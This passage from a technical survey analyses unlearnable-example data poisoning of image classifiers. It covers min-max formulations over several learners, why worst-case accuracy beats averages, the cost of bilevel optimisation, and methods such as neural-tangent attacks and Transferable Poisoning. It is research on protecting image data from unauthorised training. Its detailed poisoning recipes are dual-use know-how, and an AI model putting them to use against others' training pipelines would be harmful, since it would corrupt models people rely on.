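The order of the minimum and the maximum matches the order in which the two sides act. The poisoner releases the data and cannot change it afterwards, as *Unlearnable Examples* already assumed in 2021. The trainer then chooses a learner after seeing the poisoned data. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds.

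The order matters a great deal. Take two poisons from Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10: error-minimising noise (18.47% for supervised learning, 88.81% for SimCLR) and contrastive poisoning made with SimCLR (93.80% and 38.70%). If the trainer had to announce a learner first, the poisoner would pick the matching poison, and the trainer could get no more than 38.70%. But the poisoner has to go first. The trainer then answers error-minimising noise with SimCLR and contrastive poisoning with supervised learning, so the poisoner can do no better than 88.81%. Going first costs the poisoner 50 points here. In general,

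$$\max_{k}\,\min_{\delta}\,A_k(\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\delta}\,\max_{k}\,A_k(\delta),$$

which says that a player never loses by seeing the other's move.

Researchers had described poisoning as a leader-follower game before, but with a single learner. An appendix to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) sets out unlearnable examples in this way. Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, developed the idea a month before the two-learner formula, which two of them went on to co-write. They also dealt with the problem of many near-equal solutions. For a poison $\delta$, let $\mathrm{BR}_\eta(\delta)$ be the set of all parameters whose training loss is within $\eta$ of the lowest possible. The poisoner then solves

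$$\min_{\delta}\;\sup_{\theta\in \mathrm{BR}_\eta(\delta)}\;\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}_a(x,y;\theta)\big]\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the loss on clean data by which the poisoner judges success. The supremum (the maximum, or the limit if no single $\theta$ reaches it) picks the solution that is luckiest for the trainer. This is also a worst case, but over the possible outcomes of one learner instead of over different learners. A complete version of the problem would have both.

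Liu, Wang and Gao proved that a best poison exists in their game if the parameters stay within a closed, bounded region and the losses are continuous. The quantity the poisoner minimises is then lower semicontinuous, meaning that it may suddenly drop at a point but never suddenly rise there, and such a function reaches its minimum on a closed, bounded set. The largest of finitely many lower semicontinuous functions is also lower semicontinuous, so a best poison against $K$ learners exists too, at least when a continuous loss replaces accuracy.

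A poison that is optimal against one learner may do very little to another. Liu, Wang and Gao built an attack from their game. SimCLR reached 88.8% accuracy when Wang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 poisoned with this attack.

The trainer in the $K$-learner formula can only lower the loss on poisoned images while training each model, but then picks the finished model that does best on clean images. Making that pick takes either a clean test set or luck. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that a model trained on unlearnable data also scores well on validation images split off from the same release. A trainer with no other test data would therefore see high scores for every model and might choose badly. In that case the formula is pessimistic for the poisoner, but the maximum still limits how well any model in the set can do on clean images.

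### Why the maximum and not the average?

An average over learners would be easier to optimise, but a poison can do well on average and still fail completely against one learner. Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of five learners on poisoned copies of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, so guessing scores 1%. The table gives their figures for four attacks, along with averages calculated from those figures. T-AAP is their variant of class-targeted adversarial poisoning, made with the strong augmentations of contrastive learning, and Transferable Poisoning is Liu and colleagues' attack.

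| Attack | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted adversarial poisoning | 42.7 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 42.7 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poisoning | 3.2 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 26.1 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 28.8 |
| T-AAP | 7.3 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| Transferable Poisoning | 7.5 | 6.7 | 21.9 | 27.0 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 27.0 |

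Untargeted adversarial poisoning and T-AAP look equally good on average, with accuracies of 17.5% and 17.7%. But a trainer can get 42.7% on the untargeted poison by using supervised learning, while no algorithm in the table gets more than 21.3% on data poisoned with T-AAP. The average also ranks the untargeted poison above the class-targeted one and Transferable Poisoning above T-AAP, and the worst case reverses both rankings.

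The average also depends on how many similar learners are in the set. Four of these five are contrastive, so they make up most of the average, and a poison that works only on them can still score well. If supervised learning counted for half and the four contrastive learners together for the other half, the untargeted poison would average 27.0% and T-AAP 13.8%, so the two would no longer appear tied. Adding a near-copy of a learner already in the set doesn't change the maximum.

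Wang and colleagues have in mind a single trainer who tries one algorithm after another until something works, so only the highest accuracy matters. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each learner is, would make sense if the poisoner expected many trainers who each stick to one learner. For example, an owner of photographs might want to reduce their total usefulness to all of those trainers.

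The two scores are closely related mathematically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, studied a similar problem for adversarial examples, where an attacker wants one altered image to fool $K$ finished models at once. They used the fact that a maximum is a weighted average whose weights an opponent gets to choose. In the notation for poisoning,

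$$\max_{k}A_k(\delta)\;=\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,A_k(\delta),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1 .$$

The opponent puts all the weight on the learner with the highest accuracy, while the ordinary average fixes every weight at $1/K$. Equivalently, the poisoner chooses $\delta$ to minimize a number $t$ such that $A_k(\delta)\le t$ for all $k$. This bound holds for every learner in the set, which no average can guarantee, because a low average can include one very high accuracy. The more learners there are, the less that one accuracy raises the average.

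Wang, Zhang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-\mathbf{1}/K\|_2^2$, to stop the weights from jumping from one model to another during optimisation. With $\gamma=0$ the problem is the pure worst case, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the average. On CIFAR-10, their method improved on the conventional attack by 9% to 35% on average, depending on the task. They could compute each loss directly because their models were already trained, whereas a poisoner needs a whole training run to compute one value of $A_k(\delta)$.

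### A tested worst case is a lower bound

Adding a learner to the set can't lower the maximum accuracy. This is true for every poison, so the minimum over poisons can't fall either. The highest accuracy measured for a poison in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on its worst case over any larger set that includes the tested learners, apart from random variation between training runs.

The worst-case accuracy can rise sharply as more learners are included. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured 38.7% accuracy for SimCLR trained on data with contrastive poisoning made using SimCLR, so the poison would seem fairly effective to someone who tested only that learner. Including MoCo raises the worst case to 69.3%, adding BYOL raises it to 79.5%, and adding supervised learning raises it to 94.5%, one point below the accuracy on clean data.

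Adding one learner can change which attack is better. Liu and colleagues tested T-AAP and UT-AAP, Wang and colleagues' untargeted version of it, on CIFAR-10. Across supervised learning and four contrastive learners, UT-AAP had the lower worst-case accuracy, 41.58% against 48.61%. But supervised contrastive learning reached 54.53% on UT-AAP and only 25.19% on T-AAP, so with all six learners in the set, T-AAP has the lower worst case, 48.61% against 54.53%.

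Even the 21.3% for T-AAP on CIFAR-100 in the table above is too low. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues separately tested FixMatch, the semi-supervised learner, on CIFAR-100 with the T-AAP poison, and it reached 25.5%. On CIFAR-10, neither FixMatch nor supervised contrastive learning exceeded the 43.3% that other learners had reached, so T-AAP's worst case there stayed the same.

Changing an algorithm's settings is enough to add a new learner to the set. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* proposes a poison designed to withstand adversarial training, in which the trainer adds harmful perturbations to the images at every step. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that models can still learn from the poisoned data if the trainer changes the settings of adversarial training. A trainer who stops early also counts as a new learner, since Wang and colleagues note that models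 may be weakly usable in the first few epochs (passes over the training set), before they fit the poison. A trainer who starts from pretrained weights does too, and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies pretrained weights as a weak point of unlearnable examples.

A trainer may also want the images for something other than classification. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested unlearnable examples on Taskonomy, a dataset with labels for several tasks. Models trained on the poisoned images still did well at semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The min-max formula would need a different measure of success to cover such tasks, since $A_k$ counts only correctly classified images.

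A single learner with 90% accuracy is enough to show that a poison fails, but however many learners fail, the next one might still succeed.

### The set of learners needs a limit

It would be natural to avoid the problem by taking the maximum over every possible learner. But then the formula has nothing left to say about poisons. One possible learner ignores the training data and returns a classifier that somebody has already trained on other photographs. If that classifier has 95% accuracy on clean images, it has 95% accuracy whatever the poisoner does, so

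$$\max_k A_k(\delta)\ge 95\%\quad\text{for every }\delta .$$

For each classifier, there is a learner that always returns it. The maximum accuracy over all learners is therefore the accuracy of the best classifier, which is the same for every poison, including one that leaves the data unchanged.

The requirement that each model minimise its own training loss doesn't rule this learner out, because the formula allows any loss. If $\theta^*$ are the parameters of the finished classifier, the loss $\|\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2$ is smallest at $\theta=\theta^*$ for any training set.

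The same issue comes up in Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, who define the "true learnability" of a poisoned dataset as

$$\max_{\hat\theta\in\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathbb{D}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\hat\theta}(x)=y\big],$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ is clean data and $\Theta$ contains all parameters that a learning algorithm could select. The poisoner's aim is to make this maximum small. Wang, Xue and colleagues call the calculation intractable when $\Theta$ is unknown, and go on to consider only parameters close to those of a surrogate model. If $\Theta$ really contains all parameters, though, the trouble is worse than intractability. The poison no longer appears anywhere on the right-hand side, so nothing the poisoner does can change the value.

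Liu and colleagues' requirement that learners be competitive on clean data doesn't solve this, because the learner that always returns the 95% classifier also returns it when the data is clean, and so easily meets the requirement.

The unwanted learner is the one whose output doesn't depend on the data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) excludes such learners, for a different theorem, by considering only "plausible" learners, whose predictions follow the labels. Suppose a learner calls a photograph "cat" with probability 70% and "dog" with probability 30%. If someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set, a plausible learner must now call the photograph "dog" with probability 70% and "cat" with probability 30%.

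A learner that ignores the data makes the same predictions before and after the swap. To be plausible, it would have to give "cat" and "dog" equal probability, and likewise every other pair of classes, so it would have to guess at random. The learner with the ready-made 95% classifier is therefore not plausible.

A plausible trainer may still start with a perfect feature extractor, a network that groups pictures by class without naming the classes. The trainer then needs the released labels only to name each group. Wang, Levine and Feizi use this situation as their easiest example. In their setting, an attacker who can insert and remove training examples defeats any plausible learner by tampering with a share of the data on the order of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of classes. A poisoner who must keep the labels correct and the pictures almost unchanged cannot do that. If the extractor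 still groups every perturbed cat with the other cats, all the labels in that group are "cat", and the trainer ends up with an accurate classifier.

To exclude this trainer too, the restriction has to cover where the learner gets its knowledge. It could require the learner to start from random weights, use a standard loss with no finished model built into it, and train on no images except the released ones. The experiments behind the worst-case figures above come close to this restriction because they use a short list of standard learners and train their features on the poisoned data. The restriction gives the formula a meaningful answer, but that answer applies only to trainers without a good pretrained model, and many real trainers have one.

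Another way out is to change the score. According to *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, adding poisoned data to clean data should give no better results than training on the clean part alone. If $C$ is the clean data a trainer already has and $P_\delta$ is the poisoned release, this suggests

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{k}\;\big[A_k(C\cup P_\delta)-A_k(C)\big].$$

A learner that ignores its data gains nothing from the release, so it no longer dominates the maximum. The trainer with the perfect feature extractor still gains if $C$ lacks labels for some classes, because the release supplies them. Measuring this gain seems right for a data owner, who can't stop others from having good models but may not want the released data to improve them.

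None of these restrictions makes the worst case low by itself. The learner in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* trains on the poisoned data, but its accuracy on clean images is provably similar to its accuracy on poisoned ones if the perturbations are small enough. If it classifies held-out poisoned images well, it must also classify clean ones well, so the worst case over any set of learners that includes it is high against such perturbations.

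## Why can the problem not be solved exactly?

Nobody can list every learner that a trainer might use, and nobody can compute the best poison even for a short list of learners. Faster computers would help only with the second problem.

### The list of learners has no end

Liu and colleagues call direct optimisation infeasible partly because it is difficult to enumerate all training algorithms. They tested their attack on six learners and five architectures, which already gives 30 combinations. Allowing ten values each for the learning rate, augmentation strength and number of epochs would raise this to 30,000 combinations, and a trainer can also pick values in between.

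Some learners don't exist yet when the poisoner releases the data. Error-minimising noise dates from 2021, but UEraser, which trains with adversarially chosen augmentations, dates from 2023, so a poisoner in 2021 could not have included it in the maximum. In Liu and colleagues' tests, UEraser raised the accuracy of a supervised model trained on data with error-minimising noise from 18.47% to 72.02%.

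In practice, every poisoner optimises against a few learners and hopes that the rest will fail in the same way.

### One learner is already too hard

Even if the trainer commits to one particular supervised learner, the poisoner faces a two-level problem, in which the inner level trains the model and the outer level chooses the perturbations. To improve the perturbations by gradient descent, the poisoner needs to know how a small change to one pixel would change the trained model's accuracy on clean images.

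Accuracy has no useful gradient. It changes only when a prediction flips, so a tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves it the same, and the gradient is zero. Poisoners therefore maximise a loss instead, but a higher loss doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Suppose a model is trained on data with one of two poisons, then tested on ten clean images. With the first poison, it classifies nine images correctly with 90% confidence and gives the correct class of the tenth a probability of one in a billion. With the second, it gives the correct class of every image a probability of 20% and some wrong class 30%. The average cross-entropy is about 2.2 for the first poison and 1.6 for the second, so a poisoner who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first, even though it leaves accuracy at 90% and the second reduces it to 0%.

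Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so the poisoner can keep raising it forever on images that the model already gets wrong. When Liu, Wang and Gao used it to train their game-theoretic attack, the gradients grew about a hundred times larger than with their replacement loss, and training did not converge even when they capped the gradients. Their replacement is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sur}}(x,y;\theta) = -\max_{k\neq y}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,k;\theta).$$

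Maximising it raises the probability of the least likely wrong class. With ten classes it cannot exceed $-\log 9$, which it reaches when each of the nine wrong classes has probability 1/9 and the right class has probability 0.

The poisoner doesn't know the distribution of clean images either, and has to estimate the damage from a sample. In *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Yuan and Wu (2021) set aside 15% of the training images for this. Liu, Wang and Gao use the clean versions of the training images, so they don't need to hold any out. But the trainer's network will have seen slightly altered copies of these images, so its loss on them may be a poor estimate of its loss on new ones.

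### The gradient through training

Even with a smooth loss and a good sample of clean images, the poisoner has to work out how the trained parameters respond to the data. Demontis and colleagues give the standard derivation. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the training loss on poisoned data and $L$ the loss on clean data. If training has reached a minimum $\theta^*$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ is zero there. When the perturbations change a little, the parameters must shift so that it stays zero. Solving for that shift gives

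$$\nabla_\delta L(\theta^*) = -\,(\nabla_\delta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_\theta^2\mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L .$$

From right to left, the factors describe how the clean loss depends on the parameters, how easily the parameters move, and how strongly each pixel pushes on them.

For example, suppose the trainer fits a single number $\theta$ to $n$ data points by minimising $\frac12\sum_i(\theta-x_i)^2$, so that $\theta^*$ is their average. The second derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $n$, and the mixed derivative with respect to $\theta$ and one data point is $-1$. The formula gives a change of $1/n$ in $\theta^*$ when one data point moves by 1, as it should for an average.

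A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the matrix $\nabla_\theta^2\mathcal{L}$ has about 120 trillion entries. Some methods solve for the shift without writing out the matrix, but the formula still assumes a well-behaved minimum, which is a more basic problem. For convex models, such as logistic regression, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. A neural network has many points with zero gradient, some of which are not minima, and many of its minima lie in flat regions where the matrix has no inverse. The formula also describes how only one solution shifts, and training again from different random weights can lead to another solution that responds differently. For a contrastive learner, the poisoner would have to apply the formula twice, because the linear probe depends on the features and the features depend on the data.

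Linear classifiers avoid most of these difficulties, but even they require a lot of computation. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, point out that the usual two-level methods retrain the model many times to make poison points. They instead insert wrongly labelled points where the images of another class are densest, which requires no retraining. This did about as well as the two-level methods, or better, on small problems with two classes. But it works by breaking the linear boundary between classes, and an owner who must keep all labels correct couldn't use it.

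Liu, Wang and Gao prove that a best poison exists, both for continuous losses and for accuracy with ties counted as mistakes, but their proof doesn't show how to find one.

### What a direct search would cost

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so the poisoner has 153.6 million numbers to choose. Testing a single choice is slow. Liu and colleagues train each contrastive learner for 1,000 epochs and then its linear classifier for 100, while supervised learning takes 100 epochs in total. With supervised learning and four contrastive learners on the list, one evaluation takes

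$$100 + 4\times 1{,}100 = 4{,}500 \text{ epochs}.$$

If the poisoner improves the perturbations in 300 steps and retrains every learner after each one, the total is 1.35 million epochs.

The running time of Liu and colleagues' own attack gives a rough idea of how long that would take. The attack makes about 3,600 passes through CIFAR-10 to update networks and noise, which took 15.6 hours on an Nvidia DGX A100, or about 16 seconds per pass. At that speed, evaluating the five learners once would take 20 hours, and 300 evaluations would take about 250 days. (Linear probing epochs are faster than this, and contrastive epochs are probably slower.) Averaging over three training runs per learner, as Wang and colleagues do when they test poisons on CIFAR-10, would increase the total to about two years.

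All that computation would yield only 300 worst-case accuracies and would not show how to change the pixels. A poisoner without gradients could try changing one value at a time, but a single improvement step would take 153.6 million evaluations, or about 350,000 years. Computing the gradient by working backwards through training needs far fewer runs but much more memory. With batches of 500, SimCLR would make 100,000 updates in 1,000 epochs. Storing the parameters after each update would take over 4 terabytes, not counting the network's intermediate results.

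By comparison, error-minimising noise took 0.21 hours on the same machine. The practical methods are fast because each leaves out part of the problem. Huang, Geiping and colleagues note in *MetaPoison* that earlier poisoning attacks on neural networks relied on hand-crafted heuristics for the same reason.

### Leaving out the clean images

Error-minimising noise avoids the gradient through training, because the surrogate's parameters and the perturbations both lower the same loss on poisoned images.

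But clean images no longer appear in the objective, so nothing in it rewards damage. A network that has learned the clean images perfectly has almost no loss even without noise, so a useless poison can be nearly optimal. Only the alternating updates steer the method away from that outcome, and the same is true of contrastive poisoning.

The Return Favor Attack, which Yuan and Wu use as a baseline, still uses the clean images but drops the requirement that the parameters result from training on the poisoned data. The poisoner first finds parameters that do badly on clean validation images, then perturbs the training images so that these parameters fit them well. The poisoner hopes the trainer will end up with similar parameters, but has little reason to expect this, since many other parameters may fit the perturbed images equally well. In Yuan and Wu's tests, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned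 CIFAR-10 still reached 89.54% accuracy, compared with 91.92% when trained on clean data.

### Following only the start of training

Another option is to follow a few training steps exactly and ignore the rest. This is called unrolling. Starting from parameters $\theta_0$, the poisoner computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_t,\delta), \qquad t = 0,\dots,T-1,$$

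measures the loss of $\theta_T$ on clean images, and takes the gradient with respect to $\delta$ through all $T$ steps. This needs no assumption that training has reached a minimum, and with small $T$ it fits in memory. BAIT, a method for poisoning data against trainers who start from pretrained models, unrolls only one step.

The poisoner loses information about the long-term effect of the perturbations. In the example of the average, suppose each training step closes 1% of the gap between $\theta$ and its final value. After ten steps, moving a data point has had only $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of its eventual effect on $\theta$. All effects shrink by the same factor here, so their ranking stays the same. In a neural network, effects shrink by different factors, and perturbations that slow down the first few steps may make no difference by the end of training.

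Liu, Wang and Gao also use a short run of training, but for a different purpose. Their attack, Game Unlearnable Examples, trains a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs its perturbation. Alongside it they keep a classifier with parameters $\theta$, which they push towards a high loss on clean images. The classifier must also remain a plausible result of training on the poisoned images. To check this, they estimate how much further training could lower its loss,

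$$\hat q = \mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_T,\delta),$$

where $\theta_T$ is the result of ten more training steps from $\theta$. The algorithm then adjusts both the classifier and the generator to keep $\hat q$ small. It is a better version of the Return Favor Attack, since the bad classifier and the data that justify it develop together. It also needs only first derivatives.

However, ten steps are a weak test of whether a classifier is fully trained. If a much better classifier is a thousand steps away, $\hat q$ can still be close to zero, and the algorithm will then treat the bad classifier as fully trained, even though real training would continue and reach the better one.

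The algorithm also differs from the game it is meant to solve. In that game, the trainer gets whichever near-equal solution does best on clean images, which is the worst case for the poisoner. Liu, Wang and Gao instead minimise over the generator and the classifier together, which favours the poisoner by picking the classifier that does *worst* on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, their attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.36% to 13.25%, while error-minimising noise reduced it to 10.16%. On CIFAR-100, the two methods reduced accuracy to 8.35% and 1.90% respectively. Treating the two-level problem more faithfully therefore didn't produce a stronger poison, even against the kind of learner it was designed for. The attack's practical advantage is its generator, which can perturb new images without further optimisation. When they trained the generator on 60% of the CIFAR-10 images and used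 it to perturb all of them, the poison still reduced accuracy to about 20%.

The game has a single follower, which represents one learner, so each new learner requires a new game. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 4/255 recovered 76.96% accuracy. Liu, Wang and Gao then built an adversarial training loss into the game and trained another generator, which lowered the accuracy to between 52.79% and 60.11%, depending on the settings. No version of the game included SimCLR, which the poison barely affects.

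### Replacing training with a formula

Yuan and Wu avoid the training steps altogether by using a type of network whose training has an exact solution. As the layers of a network become infinitely wide, its behaviour during training depends only on the *neural tangent kernel*, a measure of similarity between two images:

$$k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)\big].$$

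Two images are similar if changing the parameters to alter the output for one also alters the output for the other. In the infinitely wide limit this similarity stays constant throughout training. The average prediction on validation images after training for time $t$ is then

$$\bar f_t = K_{vn}\,K_{nn}^{-1}\,\big(I - e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\big)\,Y,$$

where $K_{nn}$ contains the similarities between training images, $K_{vn}$ those between validation and training images, $Y$ the training labels, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

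Suppose there is only one training image, with similarity 1 to itself and 0.8 to a validation image. At $\eta t = 1$, the formula gives a prediction for the validation image of $0.8\times(1-e^{-1})$, or about 0.51, times the training label. With unlimited training, the prediction rises to 0.8 times the label. A perturbation that lowers the similarity from 0.8 to 0.1 would lower this final prediction to 0.1 times the label. The poisoner can compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to the perturbation directly, because the formula no longer contains the parameters.

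The perturbed images also affect one another through $K_{nn}$, but inverting that matrix for a whole dataset takes a lot of computation. Yuan and Wu therefore split CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 images and solve each block separately. With one of their two surrogates, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached 89.78% accuracy when every image was its own block, 80.34% with blocks of 100, 49.61% with blocks of 1,000, and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. The full computation took five hours, compared with five to seven days for DeepConfuse, an earlier attack that alternates between training a classifier and a noise generator.

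The poisoner still has to guess how long the trainer will train. With the other surrogate, based on convolutional networks, increasing the assumed training time $t$ from 8 to 4,096 made the poison more effective against a simple fully connected network, whose accuracy fell from 28.81% to 25.20%, but much less effective against a ResNet-18, whose accuracy rose from 33.29% to 52.51%. With unlimited training time in the formula, the ResNet-18 reached 81.45%, so an exact solution for one idealised learner can work badly against a real one.

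Yuan and Wu attribute the attack's transfer between architectures partly to the smoothness of very wide networks, much as Demontis and colleagues did for simpler surrogates. But Yuan and Wu's formula describes supervised training with a squared loss and no augmentations. It also keeps the measure of similarity between images fixed during training, whereas a contrastive learner is trained to change which images are similar. That may be why the poison hardly affects contrastive learning, with SimCLR reaching 86.9% in Wang and colleagues' tests. Even within supervised learning, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, found that several newer attacks protect data better, and that adversarial training and image transformations weaken Yuan and Wu's.

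### Using many surrogates for the price of one

If a poison made on one surrogate fits that surrogate too closely, using several should help. Training them all is expensive, so Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Protection*, take the surrogates from a single training run. They train a ResNet-18 on clean data for 120 epochs and save it at regular intervals. They then perturb each image to resemble another class according to all these saved checkpoints at once, following the sum of their gradients:

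$$G(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_k(x),\,g(y)\big),$$

where $f_k$ is a checkpoint and $g(y)$ the wrong class.

Chen and colleagues found that the checkpoints' gradients are close to perpendicular, about as different as those of separate architectures. Using many checkpoints would be pointless if their gradients were nearly the same. If 30 gradients have equal length and are exactly perpendicular, their sum has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.18, with each of them. A step along the sum therefore helps against every checkpoint, though much less than a step made for that checkpoint alone.

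They tested this with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. A ResNet-18 reached 41.35% accuracy on ordinary adversarial poisoning, 19.92% when the poison used 30 checkpoints, and 16.32% when it used 30 separately trained networks, which required 30 times as much training. Accuracy with the checkpoint version fell to 14.68% after they made each image's features match the average features of the wrong class and reduced the random variation between gradient steps.

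Chen and colleagues tested only supervised learning, on five architectures. Wang and colleagues later found that the full method reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 37.3%, a much stronger effect than that of the neural tangent or game-theoretic attacks. Most of this effect probably comes from adversarial poisoning, which alone reduced accuracy to between 41.5% and 48.4% in the same tests. The checkpoints all come from one supervised learner trained on clean images, so they represent different stages of training rather than different learners. The poisoner also weights them equally, so it optimises for the average rather than the worst case.

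### Putting weight on the hardest learner

For a finite list of learners, the worst case is the largest weighted average of their accuracies. The poisoner can therefore search for the weights and the perturbations together, a well-tested alternative to weighting the learners equally.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues do this for adversarial examples against $K$ finished models. They alternate between one gradient step on the perturbation, which lowers the weighted average, and one step on the weights, which raises it:

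$$w \leftarrow \Pi\Big(w + \beta\big[A - \gamma\,(w-\mathbf{1}/K)\big]\Big).$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $A$ is the list of current scores, $\beta$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty on unequal weights. The projection $\Pi$ makes the weights add up to 1 by subtracting the same number from each and setting any negative results to zero.

Suppose three learners have accuracies of 20%, 35% and 60% and start with equal weights. With $\beta=1$, adding the accuracies to the weights gives 0.533, 0.683 and 0.933, and subtracting 0.383 from each gives new weights of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55. The next update to the perturbation will concentrate on the learner with 60% accuracy. If the accuracies stay the same, the weights stop changing here when $\gamma=1$, but when $\gamma=0$ they keep moving until the third learner has all the weight.

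On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this method fooled four models at once on 90.16% of images, compared with 48.17% for equal weights. With equal weights, two of the models still had accuracies of 41.10% and 35.03%. The adaptive weights cut these to 7.39% and 5.81%, while accuracy on the other two models, which were easier to fool, rose by less than two percentage points each.

None of the poisoning methods above adjusts its weights like this. Updating the weights is the half of the procedure that would be easy to adopt, since it requires only the accuracies and not their gradients. A poisoner could improve the perturbations using surrogates that take little compute, and fully train the five learners only when updating the weights. Ten such updates would take about eight days at the speed estimated above.

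The other half is harder to carry over. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that their method converges, but only to a point where small changes bring no improvement, and only for losses with smoothly changing gradients. A poisoner has no reason to expect that smoothness when each score comes from a new training run. The method could also alternate between poisons without settling. Suppose the poisoner could choose only between error-minimising noise and contrastive poisoning made with SimCLR. Each poison fails against either supervised learning or SimCLR, so the method would keep shifting weight to the learner that the current poison fails against, and the poisoner would keep switching to the other poison. With weights of 40% on supervised learning and 60% on SimCLR, both poisons give a weighted average accuracy of about 61%, but the trainer can get at least 88.81% whichever poison is released.

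Adjusting the weights can therefore help only if some perturbations work against both kinds of learner at once. Transferable Poisoning searches for such perturbations by alternating between supervised and contrastive learning on a fixed schedule.

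## How does Transferable Poisoning approximate the worst case?

Transferable Poisoning makes the $K$-learner problem manageable with two substitutions. In the 2024 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues replace all the contrastive learners with a single loss made of alignment and uniformity, and replace the maximum over learners with a fixed alternation between that loss and ordinary supervised training. A theorem supports the new loss for at least some contrastive learners. The argument for the alternation is much weaker, but the poison had a lower worst-case accuracy than any rival on all four datasets they used.

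### One loss for many contrastive learners

A poisoner who makes contrastive noise with SimCLR gets noise that suits SimCLR, and other contrastive learners can often still learn from the data. The 2023 version of Transferable Poisoning used SimCLR's loss and had this weakness: when Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, SimCLR reached 31.4% accuracy but BYOL reached 61.8%. The 2024 version uses a loss that belongs to no particular algorithm, the sum of the alignment loss and the uniformity loss:

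$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AU}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{uniform}} .$$

This sum is lowest when a network maps the two views of each image to the same point and spreads different images evenly. Suppose the network turns images into unit vectors with 128 coordinates. Two unrelated vectors in such a space are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is about 2. A network that maps every image to the same point scores 0 on both losses. One that places every view at random scores about 2 for alignment and −4 for uniformity, for a total of about −2. The lowest possible total is about −4.

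Wang and Isola proved that the usual contrastive loss rewards alignment and uniformity when there are many negatives. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of negatives. They also trained networks on only the alignment and uniformity losses, and the features worked as well as or better than those from contrastive learning. MoCo fits the theorem best because its queue can hold 65,536 negatives. The theorem doesn't apply to BYOL and SimSiam, which have no negatives, so only experiments can show whether noise made with $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AU}}$ works against them.

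As with error-minimising noise, the objective does not include clean images. The attack relies on the loss being higher on clean images than on poisoned ones, but minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AU}}$ on poisoned images does nothing to keep the clean loss high. If the network also learned ordinary visual features, the loss on clean images would fall too, and the poison would do little harm.

### One network with two heads

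Liu and colleagues use a single ResNet-18 as the surrogate for both kinds of learning. Its main part, the backbone $\theta_b$, turns an image into features. Two small heads sit on top: the supervised head $\theta_s$ turns the features into class probabilities, and the contrastive head $\theta_c$ turns them into the vectors that $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AU}}$ compares. The attack alternates between two problems,

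$$\min_{\delta}\min_{\theta_b,\theta_s}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta_b,\theta_s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\delta}\min_{\theta_b,\theta_c}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AU}}(x+\delta;\,\theta_b,\theta_c),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy. Both are error-minimising, and they share the perturbations and the backbone. Each of the 300 epochs has four stages:

1. Train the backbone and the supervised head for one pass over the perturbed images, lowering the cross-entropy.
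2. Keep the network fixed and take five PGD steps on the perturbation of every image, lowering the cross-entropy further.
3. Train the backbone and the contrastive head for one pass, lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AU}}$.
4. Keep the network fixed and take five PGD steps on the perturbations, lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AU}}$ further.

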